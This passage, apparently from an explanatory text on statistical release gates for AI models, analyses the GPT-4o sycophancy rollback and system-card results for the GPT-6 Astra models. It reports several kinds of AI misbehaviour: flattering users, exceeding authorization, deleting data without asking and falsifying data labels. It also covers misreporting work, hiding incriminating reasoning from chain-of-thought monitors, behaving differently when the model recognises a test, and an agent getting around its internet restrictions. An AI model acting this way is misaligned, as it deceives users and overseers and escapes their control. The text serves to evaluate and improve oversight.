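| Automated evaluations of ability and behavior | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | The ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Their impressions did not count as a blocking result |
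| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The scores did not show sycophancy |

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to rely on the good scores or on the few experts who were uneasy about the model. It relied on the scores and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In a blog post about the post-mortem, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the experts' judgment.

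A stricter confidence bound would not have helped, because the A/B test measured, among other things, how often users clicked thumbs up, and flattery can increase that number. The candidate may have been better by that measure, and a larger sample would have given a tighter bound and a stronger case for releasing it. Testing on fresh users protects against overfitting to a test set, but it doesn't solve this problem. The developers had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval that the test measured, so a fault that won approval in training was likely to win it again in the test.

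A test for sycophancy could have been quite small. Suppose evaluators had written 500 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan, and the current model endorsed the plan in 50 of them and the candidate in 100, an increase of ten percentage points. If the gate allowed an increase of at most two points, the candidate would fail without anyone calculating an upper bound, since the bound cannot be lower than the increase in the sample. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process.

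The withdrawal shows how long a rollback takes at this scale. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for those first days, far fewer people would have received the faulty model. But it would also have had less of the feedback that revealed the problem, and its scores might not have shown anything at that stage.

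OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, and to act on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations. These changes widen the range of faults that can stop an update, but they do not include a margin, a sample size or an error level, so an outsider still could not check whether the next update had passed.

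### Error rates in a system card

AI laboratories report their tests of a new model in a document called a *system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with that model on 3 September 2026, contains far more statistics than the GPT-4o post-mortem. Some of the results include sample sizes, so a reader can compute the bounds that a gate would use. The last column of the table gives the exact 95% upper bound for each published count.

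| Test | Bad outcomes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks inside OpenAI, flags for serious misbehavior | 34 of 54,218 | 0.083% |
| Simulated security exercise, instructions silent about internet access | 60 of 499 | 14.7% |
| The same exercise, instructions more explicitly forbid internet access | 2 of 500 | 1.25% |
| Simulated research task, falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 | 0.25% |
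| The same task, instructions explain the harm of wrong data | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |

The UK AI Security Institute ran the security exercise, in which the bad outcome was attacking systems outside the assignment, such as by inserting malicious code into a simulated open-source project. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the research task.

For the coding tasks, OpenAI took records of its employees' work with a coding agent, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete it. An automated monitor graded the results. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at this level and Astra received 34. Even if no task produced a flag for both models, the sign test gives a p-value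 of about 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Another part of the same card gives a better reason for doubt. The monitor judged misbehavior by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior. If it catches only 42% of Astra's, the two models misbehave equally often, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehavior. Nothing suggests a gap that large, and many destructive actions are visible without the chain of thought. Still, a bound of 0.083% on *flags* is a bound on misbehavior only to the extent that the monitor works equally well on the candidate.

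Tests are also less informative when the model recognizes them. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The tightest bound in the table, 0.015%, is therefore also one of the least informative. It holds for that simulated task, and a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could misbehave much more often in ordinary use.

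OpenAI printed 95% confidence intervals for its tests of known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but did not connect them to a passing score. The prompts came from programs aimed at defeating earlier GPT models, so OpenAI warns that those models' results do not represent ordinary traffic. The intervals describe how precisely OpenAI measured performance on that kind of attack.

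On image inputs, Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI comments that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This reverses a gate's burden of proof. Even a large decline is not statistically significant if the sample is small enough, so the remark alone could not justify an approval.

OpenAI released Astra despite what it describes as a substantial decrease in *monitorability*, the extent to which monitoring can detect misbehavior. It says that better alignment results made it confident enough to release the model. This may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI decided how much of one quality to give up for the other after seeing both results. Under a rule like that of Feng and colleagues, it would have had to set a margin for the decrease in monitorability beforehand, and better alignment could not have made up for exceeding that margin.

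The thresholds that OpenAI does announce work differently from a limit on risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Reaching this level obliges the company to add safeguards. The level describes how dangerous the model could be, but a gate requires an estimate of the danger that remains with the safeguards in place.

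OpenAI now has something closer to a gate for internal use. After its agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, the company introduced alignment evaluations, which it calls "blocking", that a model must pass before employees can use it as a coding agent. Use is then restricted for a period. The card describes these evaluations without giving a passing score, so the decision could depend on anything from a strict upper bound to a reviewer's overall impression.

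### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

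The press accounts agree that the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and showed more of this deceptive behavior than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. But it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports.

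These findings may have a common cause. An agent that keeps going past obstacles finishes more tasks, but some obstacles are there on purpose. Jain spoke of a trade-off. A gate based on one average score could have approved the model, because each extra completed task would have offset an unauthorized action elsewhere. OpenAI evidently did not let greater persistence make up for reduced obedience, and a rule with a separate margin for each score would not have allowed it either.

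It is impossible to say how close this was to a gate in the statistical sense, because none of these reports gives an error rate, the number of tests or the height of the "bar". They also leave unclear whether the bar was absolute or relative to GPT-6 Astra, although the comparison with the predecessor suggests that it was at least partly relative. The decision does have the right default, since OpenAI kept the existing model in service when the evidence for the candidate was not good enough, even though it had a launch date and a developer conference the next day.

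OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests a test of whether the model admits what blocked it.

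GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work honestly. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's summary of its own results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may be much better at it than GPT-6.1 was, and the decline from GPT-6 may be tiny. But without a published margin, readers can't tell whether the loss was small enough to accept or OpenAI lowered its standard. If OpenAI compares the next version only with GPT-6.2, it will measure any further decline from this lower level, so GPT-6 Astra should remain among the reference models.

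thezvi objects to reading even the unchanged scores as reassuring. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and the new model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If he is right, equal scores on the same tests could hide a decline.

OpenAI also adjusted the new model's refusals after finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well. Under a gate, the adjusted model would count as a new candidate.

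### A release record that a reviewer can audit

Most of these uncertainties would disappear if the deployer recorded each decision in a fixed form. It should write down the rules before the test and the results after it. The following is a possible record for the clinic's candidate. The clinic plans ten releases, divides a 5% error budget equally among them, and has a separate margin for sensitivity. A *fingerprint* is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

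| Entry | The clinic's record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen candidate | Model file, instructions and settings, with fingerprint | The fingerprint matches the tested version |
| Loss | Wrong label = 1, right label = 0; sensitivity scored separately | The clinic chose the scores before the test |
| Limit | Error rate below 11%; sensitivity less than 5 points below the reference model | The same |
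| Reference models | The current model, which is also the first one released | A frozen copy still runs |
| Sample | 2,000 messages drawn at random from all those received in two weeks after the freeze; 200 urgent; no labels missing | The draw can be repeated, and the developer had no access |
| Level spent | 0.5%, first of ten tests, 4.5% left | The log contains every test that the clinic started |
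| Bound | Error rate 8%, exact upper bound 9.7%: pass. Sensitivity 50% against 70%: fail | Recalculate from the stored answers |
| Decision | Reject | The decision follows from the rule |
| Fallback | Keep the current model, whose error rate has an exact 95% upper bound of 10.1% | The current model meets the limit too |
| Rollback trigger | After any release: lower bound on the error rate above 11%. The duty clinician restores the old model within an hour | Alarm log and practice runs |
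| Override | The medical director may stop or reverse a release. Nobody may approve a rejected candidate | Signed log with reasons |

A record should contain the settings of the test as well as those of the model. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. If the test settings turn out to be wrong, the deployer should add a dated correction, as OpenAI did, and apply the rule again to the new scores. OpenAI also warns in the model's card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones originally launched. A reviewer can repeat a comparison only if the record identifies the exact version of both models.

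The rollback entry needs a person and a deadline because someone has to act on an alarm. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. For a model in public use, the deployer should also practise restoring the previous version. OpenAI needed 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, which would be a long time for a clinic whose model had begun to miss heart attacks.

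A medical director who can override the gate only to stop releases cannot raise the chance of a bad approval, because a veto only removes approvals. The director can therefore stop a release on a mere suspicion, like that of the experts who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off.

No part of the budget covers approving a rejected candidate. A clinic might still want to approve one in an emergency, for example if the current model fails completely and the nurses cannot read every message. It should then record that the release was made outside the gate, name the person responsible, set a date for withdrawing the model, and stop claiming the 5% guarantee for the series.
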